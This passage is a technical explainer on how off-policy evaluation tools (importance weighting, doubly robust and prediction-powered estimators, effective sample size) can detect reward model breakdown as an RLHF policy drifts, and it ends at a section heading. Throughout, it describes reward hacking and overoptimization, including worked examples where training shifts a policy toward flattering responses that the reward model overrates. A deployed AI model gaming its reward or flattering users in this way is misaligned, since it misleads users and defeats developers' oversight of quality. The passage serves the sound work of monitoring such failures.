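# Detecting reward model breakdown under policy drift with off-policy evaluation tools

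## How does a changing policy make a reward model unreliable?

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses in place of a human judge. It is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, and many chat models since. People compare a limited number of responses, developers fit the reward model to those comparisons, and a training algorithm then changes the language model so that its responses score higher. The comparisons cover responses from one version of the language model, but the reward model has to score responses from later versions that write differently, so the scores can keep rising while the responses get worse.

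Off-policy evaluation is the branch of statistics and reinforcement learning that estimates how well one policy would perform using data collected under another. Its tools reweight the old data and measure how well they still apply to the new policy. These tools look well suited to detecting when a reward model becomes unreliable, but whether they can do so for language models depends on the details of how RLHF works.

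### From comparisons to a trained policy

For a prompt $x$, a language model gives each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that make up the text). Researchers call this rule a policy. RLHF starts from a policy that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. For each of many prompts, they sample two responses from this policy, and annotators mark the one they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The policy that produced the judged responses is the labelled policy, $\mu$, which off-policy researchers call the behaviour policy or logging policy.

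Next, developers fit the reward model $\hat r(x,y)$, usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that yields a single number. The standard link between scores and preferences is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

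Under this formula, people should choose the first response 73% of the time if it scores one point higher than the second, and 95% of the time if it scores three points higher. Fitting the model means finding the parameters that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to every score changes no prediction, and a score has no meaning on its own.

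Then comes the optimization. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy (the "target policy" of the off-policy literature). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of policy drift, the growing difference between the current policy and the labelled one. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. In practice the penalty measures drift from the starting model, which in the simplest set-up is also the labelled policy. A perfect optimizer would end at a policy proportional to $\mu(y \mid x)\,e^{\hat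 r(x,y)/\beta}$, which is the old policy with more weight on high-scoring responses.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimize against a reward model and needs no training. It draws $n$ responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The standard expression for the resulting divergence from the starting policy is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats when $n = 1{,}000$.

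### The gold-model experiment

Measuring when optimization starts to do harm takes many trusted judgments, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest and optimized policies against them. Because the gold model could score any response cheaply, they could track the gold reward at every stage of optimization.

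The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold reward rose at first, then levelled off and fell. The stage at which the two part company is called overoptimization. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two curves fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient above. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n form after seeing data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit the data up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. $\beta$ fell smoothly as reward models grew, which made the peak later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than roughly 2,000 the reward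 models did barely better than chance.

One of their prompts asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten samples, the small reward model scored "a sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among a hundred, the top answer was "a tornado", which scored 0.90 on the small model and −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, it was "a pothole", which the gold model scored above the sponge. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the clean rise and fall appears only in averages. The pothole's score also illustrates that a gold model is itself a reward model and makes errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want.

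No single KL divergence threshold can warn of reward model breakdown under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold reward at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The paper notes that this result might depend on its training settings.

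### What later work confirmed and changed

The same rise and fall has also appeared when answers are checked against known solutions, a firmer standard than a gold model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As $n$ grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same pattern on GSM8K.

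*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the gold-model design at a larger scale and examines the effect of the amount of label data. It used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Its theory puts the achievable gain at about $\sqrt{\min\{\ln M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget. The useful budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of $M$, so doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. In the experiments, the peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely, but $\ln M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and left policy training for later work.

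The gold reward does not always decline, however. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under best-of-n and related selection methods, it either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Which pattern occurs depends on how the gold reward varies with the reward model's score.

Harm can also occur while the logged divergence is small. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model trained against a proxy reward fell from 50% to 33% accuracy between training steps 15 and 45, while the proxy reward rose and the logged KL went from 0.0009 to 0.007. The test set had only 84 examples, so the drop amounts to 14 answers, but by the end of training the model had lost 43 percentage points on a larger set of 320. Training software often logs KL as an average per token. If it did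 so here, a 500-token response would have drifted by about 3.6 nats. Still, the result fits Gao and colleagues' point that, in principle, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL, and a large change unrelated to the reward can add KL without affecting quality.

The reference used for the penalty also seems to matter more than the 2022 result suggested. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of loosening the penalty during training. Periodically resetting the reference to the latest policy gave higher gold reward than keeping the original reference and weakening $\beta$ on a schedule.

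### Unfamiliar responses and familiar errors

A falling gold reward can have two causes. In one, the current policy produces responses unlike any that people judged, and the reward model extrapolates badly. For example, if longer answers were always better in the labelled data, a reward model fitted to that data will keep giving higher scores to longer answers, well past the length at which extra words stop helping. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) offers evidence that such departures are common. Across 15 datasets and four language models, responses that exploited the reward model lay far from the starting policy's responses in the reward model's internal representation, while normal responses stayed close.

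The other cause does not require the policy to produce new kinds of responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats both KL-penalized training and best-of-n as reweightings of what the starting policy already does, so any flaw that is overrepresented among high-scoring responses becomes more common. Suppose a fifth of the starting policy's responses flatter the user's opinion, and the reward model scores these one point too high but otherwise scores all responses equally. With a penalty coefficient of 0.5, the ideal optimizer multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^2$, which raises its share from 20% to 65%. Annotators may have seen hundreds of flattering responses, but the reward model had this error from the start, and optimization moved the policy towards it.

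It is less clear how much each cause contributes to the observed decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to unfamiliar responses. They argue that if the reward model's score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high score would partly select for noise, but the gold reward would still rise, only more slowly than the score. Such noise therefore cannot explain a fall, but errors concentrated among the top scores can. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses from one policy to one prompt and made the gold reward fall as the score rose, but only among the top-scoring responses. Best-of-n selection then made the gold reward rise and later fall as n increased, even though every response came from the starting policy.

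Reward model error, meaning gold reward minus score, matters when it becomes more negative on the responses that optimization favours. The size of the error alone tells us little. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks responses perfectly and does no harm.

### Support and coverage

On paper, the labelled policy never rules anything out. A language model's final layer applies a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities that are all above zero, so every response has some chance of appearing. Statisticians say that the labelled policy has full support. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rely on this fact to justify reweighting old labels by the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$,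 known as the importance weight. (Sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens take the guarantee away.)

However, a response can have nonzero probability under the labelled policy and still be missing from the dataset. Suppose the policy produces a certain kind of response once in a million. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 responses, and there is about an 82% chance that none of them is of this kind. Such responses have support but most likely no coverage, meaning no labelled examples, and the current policy may be about to produce them more often.

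A modest KL divergence does not rule this out. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy within $\varepsilon$ nats of the starting policy can still make a response up to $e^{\varepsilon/\pi(y \mid x)}$ times more likely, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the current policy's probability of giving that response. If $\varepsilon = 5$ and the current policy gives the response one time in ten, the factor is $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

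*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of the consequences. Three responses have true acceptability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A faulty reward model mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The third response is the worst but scores highest. The starting policy rarely produces it, so nearly all labelled pairs would compare the first two, which the reward model ranks correctly, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons would look excellent. This may partly explain the weak correlation that Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* between scores on reward model benchmarks and the performance of the optimized policies.

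Huang and colleagues quantified the dependence on coverage with a lower bound. Let $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses. Let $C$ be the average, over a better policy's responses, of the ratio of each response's probability under that policy to its probability under the starting policy. Any method of choosing responses will in some cases fall short of the better policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^2}$. If the typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and $C = 100$, the shortfall can be 0.25. This is a worst case, and real reward models often generalize better.

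### Cheap responses, scarce labels

Off-policy evaluation was developed for a different problem, in which new policies are hard to test directly. For example, a hospital may want to know how a new treatment rule would do. Trying the rule on patients is slow and may be dangerous, so analysts learn what they can from records of past treatments and outcomes.

Developers can easily sample a million responses from a language model's current policy, score them with the reward model, and compute the probability of each under the old and new policies. But trusted judgments of those responses are scarce. Ackermann and colleagues call fresh human comparisons costly and time-consuming, and because the policy changes with every update, the labels soon describe an outdated policy. Trusted judgments are easier to get where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, but Liu and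 colleagues note that such checks capture only a narrow notion of quality and do not directly cover helpfulness, safety or tone.

The quantity of interest, the current policy's average gold reward $r^*$, therefore splits into a cheap part and an expensive one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^* - \hat r].$$

Estimating the first term requires only computing time. The second term is the average reward model error on the current policy's responses, but the existing labels are for responses from $\mu$. Most of those labels are also comparisons, which give the difference in gold reward between two responses but not the reward of either one. Training has also selected the current policy for high $\hat r$, which pushes the second term down wherever the reward model scores responses too high.

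## How can old labels estimate the reward model's error on new outputs?

Reweighting the old labels can estimate the reward model's error on the current policy's outputs. If the current policy gives a response ten times as often as the labelled policy did, the label on that response counts ten times as much. If the current policy has nearly stopped giving a response, its label counts very little. Horvitz and Thompson worked out this idea for sample surveys in 1952. It is easiest to follow when people have given each labelled response its own gold reward, but it also works for comparisons between two responses, with larger weights.

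### Reweighting the labels

Let $w(x,y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$ be the importance weight. For any function $f$ of a prompt and a response,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(x,y)\,f(x,y)\big] = \sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,f(x,y) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,f(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(x,y)\big].$$

The probability $\mu(y \mid x)$ cancels, so an average over old responses equals an average over new ones. This requires $\mu$ to be above zero wherever $\pi$ is. Applying it to real labels also requires that the prompts come from the same distribution and that people judge a given response the same way whichever policy wrote it. The last condition is plausible when annotators see only the text, but fails if the guidelines change between labelling rounds.

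If $f$ is the gold reward, the identity gives the importance sampling estimator, which averages the $n$ labelled rewards $r^*_i$ with their weights $w_i$. A self-normalized version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r^*_i, \qquad \hat V_{\mathrm{SN}} = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i\, r^*_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}.$$

The weights average 1 in expectation but rarely in a given sample, and the division corrects for this. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the self-normalized form as less variable but slightly biased, with a bias that vanishes as data accumulate. Plain importance sampling can also give an estimate outside the range of the observed rewards. *Estimators*, a documentation page for the Open Bandit Pipeline software, points out that the self-normalized estimate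 always stays within that range.

### Adding the reward model's scores

Importance sampling makes no use of the reward model. The direct method uses nothing else. It samples $N$ responses $\tilde y_j$ from the current policy and averages their scores:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat r(x_j,\tilde y_j).$$

This is the average reward that developers watch rise during RLHF. Because $N$ can be very large, almost all of the average's error comes from the reward model. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan et al., 2015) explains that the error arises because developers fit $\hat r$ without knowing the new policy, so $\hat r$ may be accurate mainly on responses that the new policy never gives.

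A small set of labels can correct the average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, add the mean error that the predictor makes on labelled examples:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \hat V_{\mathrm{DM}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r^*_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

Establishing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human-labelled images with the predictions and 449 without them. In its basic form, the method assumes that labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution. Policy drift breaks this assumption. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that the resulting bias is exactly the difference between the reward model's average error under the policy whose outputs were labelled and under the current one. A detector of reward model breakdown has to measure this difference.

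The doubly robust estimator restores the weights:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \hat V_{\mathrm{DM}} + \hat c, \qquad \hat c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(r^*_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) brought it to policy evaluation in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, from earlier work on surveys and missing data. Setting $f = r^* - \hat r$ in the identity above gives

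$$\mathbb{E}[\hat c\,] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^* - \hat r].$$

The correction term is therefore itself an estimate of the reward model's average error on the current policy's responses, the expensive quantity that the training curves leave out. The result holds for any fixed reward model, however bad, provided the weights are right. Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions*, where the quality of the predictor affects only the variance. A developer who wants a warning rather than an estimate of the policy's value could simply track $\hat c$ from one checkpoint to the next. (Some training methods use the same correction to repair the reward instead of monitoring it.)

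A negative $\hat c$ alone doesn't show overoptimization. The gold reward is the score plus the error, so its average falls between two checkpoints only if the average error drops by more than the average score rises.

### Three kinds of response

Suppose that a policy can give only three types of response to a prompt, and that each type has a fixed gold reward.

| | Plain | Detailed | Flattering |
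|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under labelled policy | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Probability under current policy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Importance weight | 0.33 | 0.86 | 10 |
| Gold reward | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Reward model score | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Reward model error | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |

The reward model is perfect on 95% of the labelled policy's outputs, but training has moved half of the current policy's probability to flattery, the one type of output that the reward model gets wrong. The average score has risen from 0.59 to 0.76, while the average gold reward has fallen from 0.555 to 0.41. The direct method estimates the current gold reward as 0.76. Prediction-powered inference gives 0.725 on average, because flattery is so rare in the labelled data that the unweighted correction is only −0.035. The doubly robust method weights flattery by 10, so its correction has an expected value of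 $0.05 \times 10 \times (-0.7) = -0.35$ and its estimate is 0.41 on average, which matches the gold reward.

With 20 labels, however, there is a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that none of the responses is flattering. Every observed error is then zero, and so is the correction. The table shows the results for different numbers of flattering responses among the 20, when seven are detailed and the rest are plain.

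| Flattering labels among 20 | Probability of this number | Importance sampling | Self-normalized | Prediction-powered | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.66 | −0.29 |

The doubly robust estimator is right on average because its underestimates and overestimates cancel across datasets, but a developer has only one dataset. The correction's standard error is 0.34, about as large as the correction itself. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 930 old labels. Judging 20 fresh responses from the current policy would give a standard error of 0.08, which would take about 380 old labels to match.

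Plain importance sampling has the lower standard error here, 0.09 against 0.34 for the doubly robust estimator. For flattering responses, importance sampling multiplies the weight of 10 by a gold reward of 0.2, whereas the doubly robust correction multiplies the same weight by an error of 0.7. In the formulas of Dudík and colleagues, much of the doubly robust estimator's variance grows with the square of the reward model's error, so the estimator beats importance sampling when the errors are smaller than the rewards. *Estimators* gives a similar warning about wrong reward models. This is a problem for an alarm, because the correction gets noisier as the reward model gets worse. But importance sampling's advantage depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If every gold reward and every score were five points higher, its standard error would rise to 2.4, while the doubly robust estimator's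 would stay at 0.34.

### What "doubly robust" guarantees

The name refers to two chances of being right. In many applications, analysts don't know the old policy's probabilities and have to use estimates $\hat\mu$. Dudík and colleagues proved that the bias is then

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\mu(y\mid x)}{\hat\mu(y\mid x)}\Big)\big(r^*(x,y)-\hat r(x,y)\big)\Big]\Big|.$$

The estimate's bias is an average of products of the error in the probabilities and the error in the reward model, so it vanishes if either is right. Suppose the records put the labelled policy's rate of flattery at 0.10 when it is really 0.05. The weight halves from 10 to 5, the expected correction shrinks to −0.175, and the estimate converges to 0.585, an error that more labels can't remove. If the reward model had scored flattery correctly, the wrong record would not have biased the estimate.

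Developers who ran the policy whose outputs were labelled can compute its probabilities, so in RLHF the guarantee's condition on the weights seems more likely to hold than its other condition. The weights can still be wrong, for instance if the developers sampled responses at one temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) and computed probabilities at another, or if the comparisons came from several models and nobody recorded which.

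Small errors in both models can be enough to remove the benefit of a doubly robust estimator. In *Demystifying Double Robustness*, Kang and Schafer (2008) simulated a survey with missing answers in which both models were wrong, but not badly. None of the doubly robust methods they tried did better than simply predicting the missing values with a regression.

With a reward model, the two halves of the doubly robust estimate also tend to fail on the same responses, even when every weight is exactly right. Where coverage is low, the reward model had few examples to learn from, and the correction has few labels and large weights. Xiang and colleagues prove that, in a finite sample, the correction can't exceed the largest reward model error multiplied by the average weight among the labelled responses. When that average is close to zero, the correction is too, and the doubly robust estimate is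 close to the direct method's. In the example with no flattering labels, the average weight is about 0.5, but the correction is zero because the reward model has no error on the remaining labelled responses.

Common ways of reducing the variance make this worse for an alarm. Switch-DR, one of the variants that *Estimators* lists, drops the correction for any label whose weight exceeds a threshold. A threshold below 10 would drop the correction for every flattering response in the example and leave the estimate at 0.76. Another variant replaces $w$ by $\lambda w/(w^2+\lambda)$, which with $\lambda = 100$ cuts the flattering weight from 10 to 5 and barely changes the others. These methods add some bias to make the estimate more stable, which is sensible if the reward model is roughly right, but a monitor also has to work when it isn't.

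A better estimator also couldn't remove the noise in human judgments. Jiang and Li extended the doubly robust method to sequences of decisions and derived a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator when analysts assume almost nothing about the problem. Text generation fits their setting, with each token as a decision and the reward arriving at the end. The bound then includes the average product of the squared weight and the variance of the judgments. If people in the example gave yes-or-no verdicts whose averages were the gold rewards, 20 labels would leave a standard error of 0.21 even with a perfect reward model.

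### Why the labels must be held out

Using labels from the reward model's own training data would tend to hide its errors on new outputs, because training pushes errors on the labelled responses towards zero whether or not the reward model has learned anything general. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the predictor reproduces every label exactly, so every error in the correction is zero and only the direct method remains. In the three-type example, a reward model could memorize the one flattering response in its data, score it 0.2, and go on scoring all other flattery at 0.9. The correction would be zero and the policy would keep getting worse.

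Less extreme overfitting causes a milder version of the problem. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), Song, Kluger and colleagues predicted house prices from satellite images and then reused the training data for the correction. The errors looked too small, and the confidence intervals were too narrow.

One remedy is to divide the labels into several parts, train a model on all parts but one, compute its errors on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) develops the method, which uses every label for both training and correction. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that this approach keeps the estimate unbiased whatever algorithm fits the model.

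It suits RLHF less well. Training several reward models takes more compute, and the method would estimate their errors rather than those of the model used to train the policy. Jiang and Li also require both the reward model and the evaluated policy to be independent of the labels used in the correction. Suppose an annotator overrates one response by chance. The reward model learns to favour responses like it, training makes them more common, and the overrated response gets a large weight when its label is used in the correction. The estimate of the gold reward is then too high. Training a second reward model without that label doesn't help, because the label has already influenced the policy.

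Reserving a set of labels that is never used in training avoids both problems. As Jiang and Li note, the policy and the reward model can then depend on each other in any way, which matters for RLHF because the policy is trained against the reward model. But if developers repeatedly use $\hat c$ to choose checkpoints or adjust the penalty, the policy begins to depend on the reserved labels too, and the set is no longer separate.

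### From single responses to preference pairs

Most RLHF labels are comparisons, so the weight has to cover two responses. If the labelled policy produced them independently, the probability of the pair is $\mu(y_1\mid x)\,\mu(y_2\mid x)$, and its weight under the current policy is a product of two ratios:

$$w(x,y_1,y_2) = \frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\mu(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\mu(y_2\mid x)}.$$

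The product makes extreme weights more extreme. In the example, pairs of two flattering responses make up a quarter of the current policy's pairs but only one in 400 of the labelled policy's, so each gets a weight of 100. The variance of the weights rises from 4.3 for single responses to 27 for pairs.

The error for each pair can be defined as the actual outcome minus the reward model's predicted probability that the first response wins, with the higher-scoring response always placed first. The weighted average of these errors then shows whether higher-scoring responses win as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts among pairs from the current policy. The order matters because when both responses come from the same policy and are ordered randomly, the outcome and the predicted probability each average one half, so the average error is zero even if the reward model is wrong.

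Another option is to reweight only $y_1$, as if it came from the current policy, and treat $y_2$ as a sample from the labelled policy. This needs only one ratio per pair, and the weighted share of wins for $y_1$ estimates how often the current policy would beat the labelled policy. If people in the example chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the gold rewards, the reward model would predict that the current policy wins 54% of the time, while the true figure would be 46%. Using pairs also cancels out the arbitrary zero of the reward model's scores, which could be mistaken for error if the scores were compared with absolute ratings.

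*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) develops estimators directly for preference data. In its setting, a policy draws a short ranked list of distinct responses from a fixed set of candidates, and a person reorders the list. The policy's value is the probability that its first response is also the person's favourite. This measures agreement between the policy's ranking and people's preferences, not the average gold reward of its responses.

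They adapted the direct method, importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator to such lists, and proved that the doubly robust version is unbiased if either the reward model or the probabilities are right. They also reduced the variance. A person's favourite depends on which responses are in the list but not on their order, so the estimator can weight the unordered set and then use the probability that the current policy would have put the favourite first. If the list contains every candidate, both policies always produce the same set, so the weight is 1.

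In simulations by Bhargava and colleagues with seven candidates per query, the doubly robust estimator over sets was the most accurate when the reward model had the right form. As they added noise to the reward model's inputs, the direct method became worse than the weighted ones, while the doubly robust estimators were less affected. They then tested 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven responses to each prompt from various language models. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, supplied the old policy's probabilities, and they evaluated mixtures that moved step by step towards Meta's Llama 3. Weighting over sets did best for lists of three or more responses, and ordinary importance sampling did worst at every length.

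The direct method worked well for pairs, but this reveals little about the method, because the true values were close to 0.5 for most prompts and a constant guess of 0.5 would have been accurate too. The weights only added noise. The test was also easier than RLHF, because Bhargava and colleagues rescaled each model's probabilities to sum to one over the seven available candidates, so no policy could produce any other response. A policy in training writes new text, and nobody can list all its possible responses to rescale their probabilities.

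Feedback from a deployed chatbot would supply many more labels, but users often choose which model to use. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and rates its summaries generously. The importance weight corrects for how often each response appears, but not for who is judging it. In the paper's analysis, a small experiment that randomly assigns models, combined with replays of each model on stored prompts, is enough to identify how good the models are. The large usage log can then make the estimates more precise, but it can't replace the experiment.

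## What do the standard weight diagnostics show, and what do they miss?

If none of the 20 labelled responses in the three-type example is flattering, the developers can't detect the reward model's error from the labels. They might detect it from the importance weights, which take little computation. Statisticians use several summaries of these weights to judge whether a reweighted average is reliable.

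### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of equally weighted responses that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones. For $n$ weights it is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 as a single weight comes to dominate. Dividing by $n$ gives the square of the mean weight over the mean of the squared weights. In a large sample the mean weight is close to 1, so

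$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n} \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]} = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{Var}_\mu(w)} = \frac{1}{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, $\sum_y (\pi-\mu)^2/\mu$, averaged over prompts. Since $w - 1 = (\pi-\mu)/\mu$, this equals the variance of the weights.

In the three-type example, the mean squared weight is $0.60 \times 0.33^2 + 0.35 \times 0.86^2 + 0.05 \times 10^2$, or about 5.3, and flattery accounts for 5.0 of that. The chi-squared divergence is 4.3 and the ESS fraction is 0.19, so 20 old labels are worth about four new ones. In best-of-1,000 sampling with no tied scores, a response at quantile $u$ of the score distribution has weight $1000\,u^{999}$. The mean squared weight is then about 500, so 5,000 old labels are worth about ten new ones.

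These conversions are approximate. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) warn in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* that ESS ignores the quantity being averaged, which can introduce a substantial error. ESS also describes self-normalized averages, whereas the doubly robust correction divides by $n$. In the example, the ESS fraction implies that 5.3 old labels match one fresh label. The true figure for the correction is 19, so 20 fresh labels matched 380 old ones. It is higher because all the reward model error falls on the type with the largest weight.

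Some developers already log an ESS during reinforcement learning, but for another purpose. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems using responses from a policy ten updates old. The ESS fraction declined and then collapsed, after which the KL divergence spiked and accuracy dropped. The weights behind this ESS compare the current policy with a recent copy of itself, so the ESS can stay high throughout a long training run while the reward model's labels become steadily more outdated.

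### How many labels a given drift requires

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence. Write $L = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$. If $n = e^{L+t}$ for some $t \ge 0$, the average absolute error in estimating the mean of a quantity $f$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi[f^2]}\;\Big(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P_\pi\big(\ln w > L + t/2\big)}\Big).$$

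The second term is small when $\ln w$ stays close to its average, $L$, for nearly all of the current policy's responses. In that case, a sample size much larger than $e^L$ is enough, and one much smaller is not. A divergence of 5 nats requires about 150 labels, 10 nats about 22,000, and 20 nats about 485 million.

One of their examples reweights 100 tosses of a fair coin to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so the threshold is about 3,700 sets of 100 tosses. The threshold is blurred because $\ln w$ has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, a factor of about 50 in either direction. The chi-squared divergence suggests a far larger sample, because $1+\chi^2$ is about 2.8 million. A sample well above $1+\chi^2$ is always enough for bounded quantities, as *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains, but it can be much more than necessary.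 *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the typical error can be moderate even when the weights have infinite variance.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against using the sample's own variance to decide whether the sample is large enough. In the coin example, they estimated the average of a quantity that always equals 1, so they knew the right answer. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small as they increased the sample from one draw to a million, which made the estimate look as if it had converged when it hadn't. Small samples contain hardly any of the rare, heavily weighted draws, so both the estimate and its apparent variance come out too low.

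Chatterjee and Diaconis then proved a general version. For any tolerance, there is a single sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have dropped below the tolerance, whatever the pair of distributions. Some pairs need arbitrarily large samples for an accurate estimate, so the test can't be valid in general. The result is conceptual, since the proof's bound on that sample size is about $10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1. They suspected that self-normalized statistics such as ESS have the same flaw, but had no proof.

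The quantity that always equals 1 provides a useful check in its own right, because its importance sampling estimate is just the mean weight, which should be 1. If $n = e^{L-t}$, then for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(\text{mean weight} \ge 1-\delta\big) \le e^{-t/2} + \frac{P_\pi\big(\ln w \le L - t/2\big)}{1-\delta}.$$

If $\ln w$ is concentrated and there are far too few labels, the mean weight will very probably be below 1. A mean far from 1 can also result from errors in computing the probabilities.

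### The largest weight, entropy and the shape of the tail

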